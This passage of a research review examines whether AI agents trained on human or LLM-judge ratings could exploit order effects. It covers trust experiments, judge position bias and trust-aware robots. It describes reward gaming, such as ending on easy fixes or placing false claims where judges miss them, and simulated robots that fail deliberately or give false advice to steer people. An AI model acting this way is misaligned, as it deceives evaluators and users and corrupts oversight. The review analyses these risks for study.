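| Severe-error half of the study | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
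| Mild-error half of the study | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image. Mild errors hardly reduced trust, and their position made almost no difference. For severe and mild errors combined, Freel and colleagues report average trust of 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. That difference of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.14 difference between the two groups that saw no errors.

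Freel and colleagues report a strong effect of timing (p < .001), but their test includes the groups who saw no errors, so the result partly reflects that errors reduce trust. Without those groups, the effect of timing is only just significant (p = .047), and the evidence that it depends on severity falls short of significance (p = .08).

For severe errors alone, the gap between first and last is 0.26 points. If the groups were evenly split, at about 45 people each, that is about 1.9 times its standard error, also just short of the usual threshold for significance. Freel and colleagues list significant differences between individual groups, but all of them are in the military setting and compare a severe late error with a mild error or with none. The list doesn't include a comparison between a severe error at the end and one at the start, which would isolate the effect of order.

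No difference between groups was significant in the social-media setting. Moderators who saw a severe error last still trusted the classifier 0.55 points less than those in the matching group that saw none, but with only about 23 people per group and a strict correction for the number of comparisons, a difference of that size was not significant. Freel and colleagues lean towards the view that timing matters only when the stakes are high, but they found no sign that the joint effect of severity and timing differed between the two settings when they tested this directly (p = .58).

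Freel and colleagues warn that a system optimised for engagement might come to end its interactions on a "high note", leaving users satisfied even if its earlier outputs were flawed. They add that reinforcement learning could produce this timing without anyone designing it. This is almost exactly the idea that agents learn to exploit order, but they present it only as a hypothesis, since they did not train a system or test deliberately ordered outputs.

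Their results are better evidence that a bad ending hurts than that a good one helps. Some participants came to think well of the classifier after an early mistake. One moderator wrote that it went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". But on average, a severe error on the first image left trust 0.42 points below the level in the matching group without errors, even after 13 correct answers in a row. An agent that made such an error early could not rely on a good ending to restore trust fully.

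### Trust during the work and trust at the end

Some robot research suggests that early failures damage trust more than late ones. Findings differ, possibly partly because researchers ask about trust at different times.

Luebbers and colleagues describe two studies by Desai and colleagues. In the 2012 study, people worked with a robot whose reliability changed during a run, and they could take over control from it. They took over more often when reliability dropped. They were slightly more likely to do so when the drop came in the middle or late in the run than at the start, but the study had too little statistical power to establish that difference. In 2013, the team asked people about their trust at regular intervals instead of only after the run. Trust fell steeply when the robot became unreliable and recovered slowly when it performed well again.

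As Luebbers and colleagues describe them, neither finding shows that an early failure reduces trust more than a late one. But when trust falls steeply and recovers slowly, the same failure can look worse if it comes early or if it comes late, depending on the measure. In an invented example, a robot does ten tasks and fails one. Trust starts at 7, falls by 3 after the failure, and rises by 0.5 after each success until it is back at 7.

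| When the robot fails | Average trust over the ten tasks | Trust after the last task |
|---|---|---|
| First task | 5.95 | 7 |
| Last task | 6.70 | 4 |

An early failure lowers the average trust over a run more than a late one does, because trust stays low for longer, but a late failure lowers a final rating more, because trust has no time to recover. A developer who rewarded an agent for average live trust would therefore encourage it to postpone its failures, while one who used a final rating would encourage it to fail early. Each interval rating that Luebbers and colleagues collected concerned only the latest video, so an old failure would not lower later scores if people answered literally.

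Trust rated during an interaction may also fall most at the first failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a robot that placed some of the pieces and made a mistake in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Participants' trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which went smoothly, and 5.69 after the first failure. The second and third failures did not lower it much further.

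If that pattern is general, the effects of failures on trust do not simply add up, and an agent judged on live trust would benefit from delaying its first failure for as long as possible. However, everyone in the experiment saw the first failure in the second puzzle, so the results can't show whether a first failure in the last puzzle would have reduced trust more, less or by the same amount.

The robot's response to a mistake seems to have affected participants' trust more than the number of mistakes it had already made. After the robot failed to grip a piece or put one in the wrong place, participants trusted it more if it acknowledged that something had gone wrong than if it carried on regardless. They trusted it about as much after a vague apology as after a correct explanation followed by a repair.

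### Early errors in a house with a robot

The strongest claims that early failures do lasting damage come from Alessandra Rossi's group. According to Freel and colleagues, a 2017 study by the group found that severe errors at the start of an interaction affected trust more than those at the end. To look for the same effect over a longer period, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues then invited six people to spend time with a robot in a real house twice a week for three weeks (*Evaluating people’s perceptions of trust in a robot*).

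The robot made two serious errors on the same day. It told a visitor personal information about the participant, and it apparently forgot to turn off the gas. For three participants this happened on the first day, and for the other three on the last. On all the other days the robot worked perfectly. At the end of the last day, an alarm sounded, the robot announced a fire in the garage, and participants had to choose how to deal with it. (There was no fire.)

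Two of the three people who had seen the late errors were willing to let the robot handle the fire, and the third wanted to tackle it with the robot. None of those who had seen the early errors trusted the robot with it, although it had since gone five days without a fault. This is the opposite of a recency effect, because the late errors had happened that same day.

Six people are far too few to establish this. If timing made no difference and two of the six happened to trust the robot, both would be in the same group 40% of the time. But the study differs from the video experiments in ways that could matter. It lasted weeks, the errors affected the participants themselves, and the outcome was a decision about an emergency instead of a rating of past work. Rossi and colleagues suspected beforehand that people forgive a late error more easily because they have already formed a bond with the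 robot. If so, primacy could matter more for an agent that works with the same reviewer for months than for one whose raters see a single episode.

Luebbers and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xu and Howard in which first impressions influenced how far people trusted a robot's advice, even after they had seen it malfunction. Participants in the Luebbers study watched six videos of a robot arm moving parts, which gave them little opportunity to form that kind of relationship with it.

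### A failure that ends in success

A late failure is fresher in the rater's memory than an early one, and no success follows it. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* on how much a later success restores confidence in the robot. They asked 326 people to bet $2 either on a robot putting a water bottle in the bin or on a coin toss, and to state how confident they were. This gave a scale from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

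Participants then watched a video in which the robot succeeded, failed, or failed and then succeeded, and placed another bet. Bets on a robot that pushed the bottle instead of gripping it fell by 3.40 points on average. When the video went on to show the robot putting the bottle in the bin, bets rose by 0.23 points, compared with 1.31 for a robot that succeeded straight away. Averaged over five kinds of failure, people who saw only a failure lowered their bets by 1.64 points. Those whose video ended in success, with or without a failure before it, raised theirs by 1.12.

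Violette and colleagues conclude that an earlier failure does not matter if the robot succeeds in the end. That is a little strong, because each group had only about 30 people. The differences between the videos that ended in success could be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real one-point difference between a clumsy success and a clean one.

Everyone then watched the robot succeed twice. Confidence rose above its starting level in every group, but people whose first video had shown only a failure still ended lower, at 3.88 compared with 4.58 for the others. This might be a lasting effect of a bad first impression, or it might be because those people had seen only two successes in total while the others had seen three.

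The success in these videos fixed the original failure, since the bottle ended up in the bin. An agent that learned to keep trying until it finished the job would be learning what its developers want. In the flat-pack experiment, by contrast, when the failures came first, the robot never delivered the missing parts, but its later successes with other parts were enough to keep its recalled rating at the average of the interval ratings. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to leave a difficult bug unfixed and end by fixing a few easy ones.

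### Which turns of a conversation count

Chatbot researchers have mostly looked for order effects in existing ratings. If people score each of a chatbot's turns and then the whole conversation, a regression can estimate how strongly each turn's score predicts the overall score. A larger coefficient for the last turn than for the first would be consistent with a recency effect. Two studies used this general approach and got opposite results.

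Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with four small language models with 90 million to about 3 billion parameters. In each chat, the worker and the chatbot took six turns each. The worker marked whether each chatbot response was engaging, human-like or interesting, then rated the chatbot on similar qualities from 1 to 5 at the end. Scores for later turns generally had larger coefficients in predicting the final ratings, which Smith and colleagues call a possible recency bias.

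They have reason to be cautious. Every conversation started with the worker typing "Hi!", and the first few turns were usually greetings and small talk. When Smith and colleagues had workers choose between two chatbots' responses at each turn, the better chatbot had little or no advantage at the start and did better later. If early turns reveal little about a chatbot's quality, a fair rater will base the overall score mostly on later ones.

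Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found that early turns carried more weight than later ones. They collected 1,131 conversations in which people looked for information they really wanted. Other people acted as the search system, because existing systems were not good enough. After each conversation, users rated every turn and then the whole conversation. Chu and colleagues used many different weighted averages of the turn ratings to predict which of two conversations the same user had liked better. The averages that favoured early turns predicted best.

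Weighting turns by position improved accuracy slightly. With the users' own turn ratings, a simple version of the method picked the right conversation 86.3% of the time when it treated all turns equally and 87.4% when it weighted them by position. With turn ratings from outside annotators, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.1%. Chu and colleagues do not mark either gain as statistically significant.

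Conversations with the search system were also very short, averaging about three turns, so "early" often means the first of three answers. Users could stop whenever they liked, and conversations that satisfied them tended to be longer. Someone who got a poor first answer may have given up before seeing any later answers that could have changed their mind.

These differences suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The first turn of a chat is a greeting, whereas the first turn of a search often answers the user's main question. Raters in both studies may have given most weight to the turns with the most important content, wherever those turns fell. If so, an agent could not improve its ratings just by moving its best work to a different position.

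### When the last turn decides the outcome

In many conversations the last turn shows whether the system has done its job. A travel assistant may ask about dates, budget and preferred airlines, and then offer a flight. If the flight is wrong, the good questions beforehand don't help the traveller much. A regression on such conversations would give the last turn a large coefficient even if every rater had a perfect memory.

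In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) took 40 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and had five crowdworkers rate each as if the recommender were a computer system. When the other person accepted a film suggested in the final turn, that suggestion influenced the overall rating more than the earlier turns did.

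The workers' explanations suggest they cared about the result. About 11% of their comments mentioned success in the last exchange, and one worker wrote that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". They were fairly tolerant of a slow start. They judged some conversations inefficient, usually because no suitable suggestion came within the first three exchanges, but still rated 64% of these satisfactory overall. That seems a reasonable way to judge for someone who wants a film for the evening.

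If people judge a conversation mainly by whether it ends with an accepted suggestion, a recommender could exploit this by holding back a good film it found at the start and offering it after several worse ones. The user would get the same film, but several minutes later. Siro and colleagues did not test whether raters would score such a conversation higher than one with the right film in the first reply. Raters who value efficiency should score the longer conversation lower.

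Analyses of existing conversations cannot easily separate a bias towards endings from a justified interest in results, because the outcome usually comes at the end. A researcher could control for task success in the regression and check whether the last turn still has extra weight. A better test would copy the robot experiment by giving an assistant several unrelated requests in one conversation, such as a recipe, a gift idea and a translation, and showing evaluators the same answers in different orders. Any preference for conversations that end on the best answer would then be an order effect.

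*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6,474 assistant turns from 90 people who used large language models to plan meals, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill. The users themselves scored each turn from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues remark that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, but they aim to predict each turn's score, not to estimate how much its position affects an overall rating.

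Their results suggest that raters differ a good deal. Scores from AI judges that knew nothing about a user correlated at 0.21 or less with that user's own scores. A judge that had a summary of the user's earlier ratings and adjusted its scores to the user's habits reached 0.36. The improvement probably reflects partly how generous each person is with high scores and partly what each person wants from an answer. If users differ as much in which turns they care about, a reward model trained on all their ratings would learn only a weak preference for any one position.

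## Tests of AI models as raters

A developer who replaces human raters with a language model, known as an *LLM judge*, loses the protection that comes from differences between people. One judge may supply every rating in a training run, so if order sways its ratings, it will probably do so in the same way each time. Doctor-R1, a medical agent, learned partly from a judge's score for each turn, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers frequently use general language models to supply the rewards when they train agents. An agent trained this way would benefit from an order that sways the judge, even if it would not impress a person.

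### Candidate order and order within a trajectory

"Position bias" can refer to the effect of which of two candidates a judge sees first, or to the effect of where things appear within a single candidate, such as whether an agent's worst mistake comes early or late. An agent can often influence the order of its own work, but the developer's software determines which candidate the judge sees first.

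The order of candidates can greatly affect which one a model chooses. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) to choose between CVs and between paint colours for a child's room. They grouped the options into four levels of quality and showed each pair in both orders. The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With randomness at its lowest setting, each model favoured one position at least 98% of the time within each quality level of colours.

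Position had been overriding the models' colour preferences, not only breaking ties. When Yin and colleagues allowed more randomness and showed both orders equally often, one colour won significantly more often than the other in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level.

More capable judges can show a smaller bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares speech systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first response by about 5%, while people showed little preference for either position. A judge can also be very sensitive to order without favouring one position much. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) found that a small model gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of English pairs, but favoured the first position by only 7 percentage points overall. In training, most of that sensitivity would add noise rather than consistently reward one position.

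Showing each pair in both orders can reduce this kind of bias, but it does not change the order of events within each trajectory. If a strong ending sways the judge, it will do so whether that trajectory is shown first or second.

### The timing of the question

How order affects people's judgments depends partly on whether they judge step by step or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether the same is true of language models by varying when they asked for a judgment. Across many models, the timing of the question produced biases opposite to people's. These biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

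If that result applies to ratings of agents, an order that doesn't improve people's ratings could still improve an AI judge's. An agent trained on one kind of rater might then learn an order that lowers its ratings from the other kind.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) found that people and models were biased in the same direction. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with one part that suggested guilt and another that suggested innocence. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both parts. In about half of the trials, they also gave an interim verdict after the first part. Each model produced 720 final ratings. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with the same cases, whose participants included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background.

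| Rater | Interim verdict | Final rating, innocence part last | Final rating, guilt part last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

All three showed recency, with a wider gap when there was an interim verdict. For GPT-4o, the interim verdict also raised the final rating whichever part came last. GPT-5.2 had a much smaller order effect than GPT-4o. The effect was reliable across all of GPT-5.2's trials after adjustment for the case, but its gap of 0.23 without an interim verdict could have come from chance differences between the cases in each group.

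The condition closest to a holistic rating gives only weak evidence that GPT-5.2 would reward a strong ending. The evidence is stronger when a judge has already given a rating partway through, so a developer who asks for interval ratings but trains the agent on the final one might increase the effect of order.

Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its gap by 0.32 points. Telling it to act as a legal expert, or to be ready to justify its rating, made no reliable difference. For GPT-5.2, the instructions to reason carefully and to act as a legal expert had no reliable effect, and the instruction to be ready to justify the rating widened the gap by 0.39 points. No version removed the order effect from either model. Because the models had to answer with only a number, these results may not apply to judges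 that write out their reasoning before giving a score.

The weaker bias in GPT-5.2 seems to conflict with the finding by Cekinmez and colleagues that newer models are more biased. Both findings could be right, because Bessis and colleagues compared only two models from one company on one kind of material. Developers can't assume that a newer judge will have a smaller or larger order effect, so they would have to measure it for the judge and the question they plan to use.

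### A judge's own earlier verdicts

An interim verdict is still in the conversation when the model gives its final one, so the model may be responding to its own earlier answer as well as to the evidence. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models for such an effect, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. They answered either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 similar questions, 90% of which had been given the same answer.

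Temkit reports that earlier answers shifted the next one towards them by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much for items the model was unsure about. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and their place in the conversation made no difference. This shift towards earlier answers would be the reverse of the pattern found in asylum judges and umpires, who became slightly less likely to say "yes" after a "yes". An agent whose segments all went to the same judge in one conversation would then benefit from easy early approvals.

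But the direction is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's formula gives a positive score to a shift towards the earlier answers, and the average score it reports is negative. The experiment also used unrelated items, whereas the segments of an episode come from one agent, so a judge that has just seen good work has some reason to expect more good work.

### Judges of long trajectories

Wang, Hu and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which agents use software tools. An AI judge picks the better trajectory in each pair. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% and GPT-5 averaged 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Other AI models supplied the correct answers, and two people who checked a sample mostly agreed with each other about which trajectory was better.

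Accuracy dropped sharply, and several judges did worse than chance, when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). This drop is probably based on few pairs, because the longest single trajectory has fewer than 30,000 tokens and two together exceed 32,000 only when at least one is unusually long. When trajectories were grouped by number of turns, accuracy rose from 59% for those of up to 5 turns to 68% for those of 16 to 20, then fell to 58% for those of more than 30.

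*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) quotes results showing a clearer decline, from an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which experts had marked which trajectories succeeded. Three AI judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis, and they warn that length may not be the cause. Long trajectories could, for example, come from harder tasks whose results are difficult to check.

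A judge that misses mistakes lets an agent earn reward for useless actions. In Plan-RewardBench, judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly. They also tended to reward retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated the identical failed call. Neither bias is an order effect, since a useless call could presumably have the same effect anywhere in the trajectory. But an agent could use such calls to change what surrounds its mistakes or to move them further from the end.

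One failure in the benchmark does involve order. Judges often failed to penalise a safety violation in the last turn if a series of harmless, successful turns came before it. A strong recency effect should have led them to penalise that violation especially heavily. The result looks more like Asch's experiments, in which a good first impression made later faults seem less serious. However, Wang, Hu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and they did not test whether the judges would have noticed the same violation at the start.

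What a judge is told to check may matter more than where a fault occurs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created 400 short customer-service trajectories, 300 of which contained one deliberate fault. A 14-billion-parameter model told to check each step flagged all 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean trajectories. When the same model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher for faulty trajectories than for clean ones, compared with 100 points when it checked each step.

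The step-checking judge often missed invented promises in the final reply. Mohammadi used four different sentences for these faults. The judge caught one sentence every time, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. An agent facing this judge would be more likely to escape detection by putting a false claim in its final reply than by skipping a required check earlier.

### Moving the same error

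No study seems to have moved one error in an agent's tool-using work from early to late and compared an AI judge's ratings of the two versions. Most of the faults Mohammadi uses belong to particular steps. For example, an agent can skip an eligibility check only before it issues the refund. KC's software can spoil a trajectory in nine ways, but none of them places the same fault at different points, and KC reports no results for trajectories.

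The closest experiment is in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where Ivry and Watanabe started with 100 safe spoken conversations of 3 to 10 turns. They made 24,000 versions, each with one turn replaced by an unsafe one. The unsafe turns covered eight kinds of harm at five levels of severity. AI models that can process audio then scored the safety of each whole conversation. The judges' performance could differ enough to matter in practice depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last.

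GPT-4o rewrote the unsafe turn to fit the surrounding conversation in each place, so part of the difference could come from the wording. An unsafe remark at the start also changes how one reads the replies to it, while a remark at the end has no replies. Still, the design is far better suited to detecting an order effect than a benchmark in which each error occurs in only one place.

Researchers have also tested order effects in simpler tasks by moving the same material to different positions. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models read ten short texts, one informative and nine neutral padding, with the informative one placed first, fourth, seventh or tenth. Four of the models tested changed their stated belief more when the informative text came first. By contrast, *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document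 Assertions* (2026) reports that models relied more on whichever of two assertions came immediately before the question. An agent could not learn a single rule from these results, because the first suggests putting the best evidence at the start and the second suggests putting it just before the request for a rating.

A direct test on agents could show a judge the same six bug fixes six times, with the one bad fix in a different position each time. The bugs would have to be unrelated, because a judge might be right to penalise an early mistake more if it affected the later work.

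### The argument that order effects are inevitable

Some researchers argue that these biases follow from how language models process text. In each layer of a model, weights called *attention* determine how much information each token takes in from other tokens. Most language models use *causal masking*, which lets a token take in information only from itself and the tokens before it. The first token can therefore influence how the model processes all the others, whereas later tokens can influence only those that follow them.

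The MIT News article *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes an earlier analysis showing that causal masking favours the beginning of the input even when the training data do not. In experiments by the same researchers, models retrieved an answer best when it was at the beginning, worst when it was near the middle, and somewhat better again near the end. Their work also suggests that a different form of masking or fewer layers could reduce the bias.

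Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, go further and present three theorems about what such models cannot avoid. They assume that attention weights are never negative and that at least one token pays some attention to an earlier one. They also assume causal masking, and that the model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens. They then define the "positional privilege" of position $j$ as all the attention it is expected to receive:

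$$\Phi(j) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=j}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[A_{ij}^{(\ell)}\right]$$

Here $A_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of tokens. If each of four tokens divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, per layer, and the last receives 0.25.

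Wu and colleagues say that privilege always falls from each position to the next. Their proof requires later tokens to attend equally to the positions being compared, but they do not list this as an assumption. The following weights satisfy their assumptions about attention and masking, but give the second token almost twice as much attention as the first.

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
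|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | | | |
| From token 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | | |
| From token 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| From token 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total received | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The first theorem requires only a comparison between the first and last positions, and that comparison still holds. In standard models each token's weights add up to 1, so the first token's weight on itself is 1, and the last position can never receive more than that. According to the theorem, reversing some input will therefore change the probability of some output.

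The theorem is much weaker than its name, "primacy bias inevitability", suggests. Its third assumption is that position affects the output, which is nearly the conclusion. Wu and colleagues also define primacy bias as any difference between an order and its reverse, so a judge influenced only by endings would count as having it. A model needs some sensitivity to order to understand language, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. The theorem does not show that a judge will rate an agent's work higher in one order than in another, or by how much.

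According to the second theorem, on anchoring, an irrelevant number placed before a question always has some effect on the answer. Wu and colleagues estimate that a typical model's answer contains at least 3.2 nats of information about the number. They call this a rough estimate, but it is impossible for most ratings, because a yes-or-no verdict can contain at most 0.69 nats and a score from 1 to 10 at most 2.3. Later layers of a model could also cancel much of the number's effect on earlier layers.

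The third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a judge's verdicts over every possible order. Ten segments have 3,628,800 orders. Averaging over a random sample of $k$ orders takes far less computation and has an expected error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.01 for 2,500. The theorem covers only averaging over orders. A judge that scored each segment in a separate conversation could not be affected by the segments' order and would need only ten readings.

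Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, by placing a misleading number in each of eight positions in a short text. The number had less influence in later positions, and their curve fitted the average results well. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to later information in the criminal cases. The theorems allow both results, so they are little help in predicting which order an agent would learn.

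They also provide little evidence about long work. Wu and colleagues predict that, under equal attention, the advantage of the first position grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) found instead that primacy weakened once the input filled more than half of a model's context window, the text it can read at once, while recency remained. That study tested how well models use information, not how they rate work. If judges behave similarly, an agent with a short trajectory might gain from a strong start, and one whose trajectory nearly fills the judge's context window would gain more from a strong ending.

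## Systems optimised against human judgment

No published study seems to have trained an agent on order-sensitive human ratings and shown that it changed the order of its work to get higher ratings. Some robots that plan around a model of human trust change the order of their tasks, but they don't learn from ratings. Some language models trained on ratings have become better at pleasing their evaluators without getting better at their tasks, but nobody has tested whether they use order to do it.

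### A robot that starts with the bottles

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) programmed a robot arm to work with a person to clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The human-robot team scored nothing when the person stepped in, gained points when the robot succeeded, and lost points if the robot dropped the can or the glass.

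People who don't trust the robot tend to step in, so a robot that can predict trust can take it into account when planning. The robot can't observe trust directly, so the model treats it as a hidden number from 1 to 7 that changes after each object. To learn how it changes, Chen and colleagues had 222 people online watch videos of the robot, choose whether to step in, and report their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high, as the belief-adjustment model would predict.

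In the model, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with a given object. If that likelihood is $b$, and success and failure score $r_S$ and $r_F$, the person lets the robot continue with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,b\,r_S + (1-b)\,r_F\,]}}$$

The last two columns below apply this formula to two invented levels of confidence.

| Object | Success | Failure | Lets the robot continue if 60% confident | Lets the robot continue if 90% confident |
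|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

Extra trust in the robot hardly changes what happens to a bottle but determines what happens to the glass, so the robot has a reason to earn trust with the bottles before it reaches for the glass.

A planning algorithm found the order, three bottles first and the wine glass last, without being programmed to use it. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the person's trust, updates it according to whether they step in, and looks for the actions with the highest expected score for the team. (This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.) A comparison robot, whose model of the person left out trust, started with the glass because it was worth the most.

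Chen and colleagues tested both robots with 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real arm. With the trust-aware robot, people stepped in to take the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person. The team's score was reliably higher in both experiments. The evidence that trust explains people's choices is weaker than these results might suggest, because the model with trust fitted the original data only slightly better than the model without it, despite having more adjustable parameters.

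By reordering its work, an optimised system changed a human judgment, the decision to let it continue. This was not exploitation, because the new order raised the team's real score and people who stopped the robot were underestimating it, as it never dropped anything in these experiments.

People's average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots, even though they intervened more with the comparison robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that a primacy effect partly explains the similar averages, because the same success raised trust more when it came early. When people let the comparison robot take the glass first, their trust rose sharply. A developer who compared only the average trust ratings could have missed that the order of the robot's actions affected people's behaviour.

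### When the robot will probably drop the glass

The planner behaves differently if the robot is bad at handling glass. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try is worth −7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. The robot therefore starts with the glass, while trust is still low and the person is most likely to stop it.

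They then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the value of moving a bottle to 0.3 points. The robot starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust must already be low, and the robot moves on to the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately drops the bottles so the person is worried enough to take over when it reaches for the glass. Dropping all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass.

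For comparison, the team ran a version designed to maximise the person's trust instead of the score. It took the glass first because the person was most likely to step in at the start, and would then never see the robot fail. Dropping the glass would also reduce trust less at that point than after a run of successes. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each version, the trust-maximising robot averaged −1.65 points and the score-maximising one −1.36.

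Of all this work, the trust-maximising robot comes closest to what a developer should worry about. It was optimised for a human judgment, ordered its tasks to improve that judgment, and produced a worse real result. The order is also consistent with the flat-pack table experiment, in which people marked a robot down heavily when its failure came last. However, only one of the two versions dropped bottles on purpose, so the gap of 0.29 points doesn't measure the effect of the reordering alone. The people in these runs were also simulated.

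Both robots' designers also gave them a model of trust, with rules for how it rises and falls, and chose their goal. An agent trained on ratings would have none of this help in finding an order of behaviour that raises its ratings.

### A robot that gives bad advice

A robot can also influence people through what it tells them. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulate a robot and a person who search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first, then recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their current trust, a number between 0 and 1.

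The robot is honest if people who don't follow its advice use their own judgment, but it manipulates them if they do the opposite of what it says. Suppose trust is one third and the robot is sure that a site is safe. Under the simulation's penalties, the team loses 6 points if the person enters without gear and 50 if the person wears it. Honest advice loses about 35 points on average, because the person does the opposite two thirds of the time, while false advice loses about 21. False advice also lowers trust when the person finds no threat, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite next time.

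When simulated people started with low trust and did the opposite of advice they distrusted, the manipulative robot got better results. With accurate sensors, its missions had an average cost of 768 points and left trust at 0.22, compared with 833 points and 0.35 when a reward for gaining trust was added. But when people ignored advice they distrusted, a robot that predicted they would do the opposite had a cost of 809 points, compared with 711 for one that predicted they would ignore it. The manipulation depends entirely on the assumption that people do the opposite of advice they distrust, which the study did not test on real people.

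Guo and colleagues made the trust reward shrink from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last. The robot was then honest in most situations at the earlier sites, but it still manipulated people at the last one, where it had almost no reward to lose and no later sites where trust would be useful. In long tasks for AI agents, an incentive that fades before the end would likewise leave the last steps the least protected.

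Their follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), designs the trust reward more carefully. It gives each state $s$ of the mission a value $\Phi(s)$, which is higher when the person has had more good experiences with the robot. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns a bonus of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Over $N$ rounds the middle terms cancel, and the discounted total is

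$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_{N+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The bonus depends only on the first and last states, so the robot gains no extra bonus by losing trust halfway and winning it back. The designer can also limit in advance how much mission performance the robot will give up for trust. In the simulations, a low limit made the robot honest in more situations, and a high limit made it honest in most.

Neither study could have found a robot that exploits order effects in trust, because the simulated people's final trust depends only on how many recommendations were right and how many were wrong. Real people's final opinion can also depend on whether the right or the wrong ones came last, so with them the same bonus would reward a robot for arranging a good final impression.

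### Feedback that depends on what came before

Human trainers' feedback depends on the behaviour they have already seen. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog over three episodes. The dog followed a script, and in the first two episodes it behaved badly, fairly well or well, depending on the participant's group. Participants tended to give positive feedback on the first step of the third episode if the dog had behaved badly before, and negative feedback otherwise.

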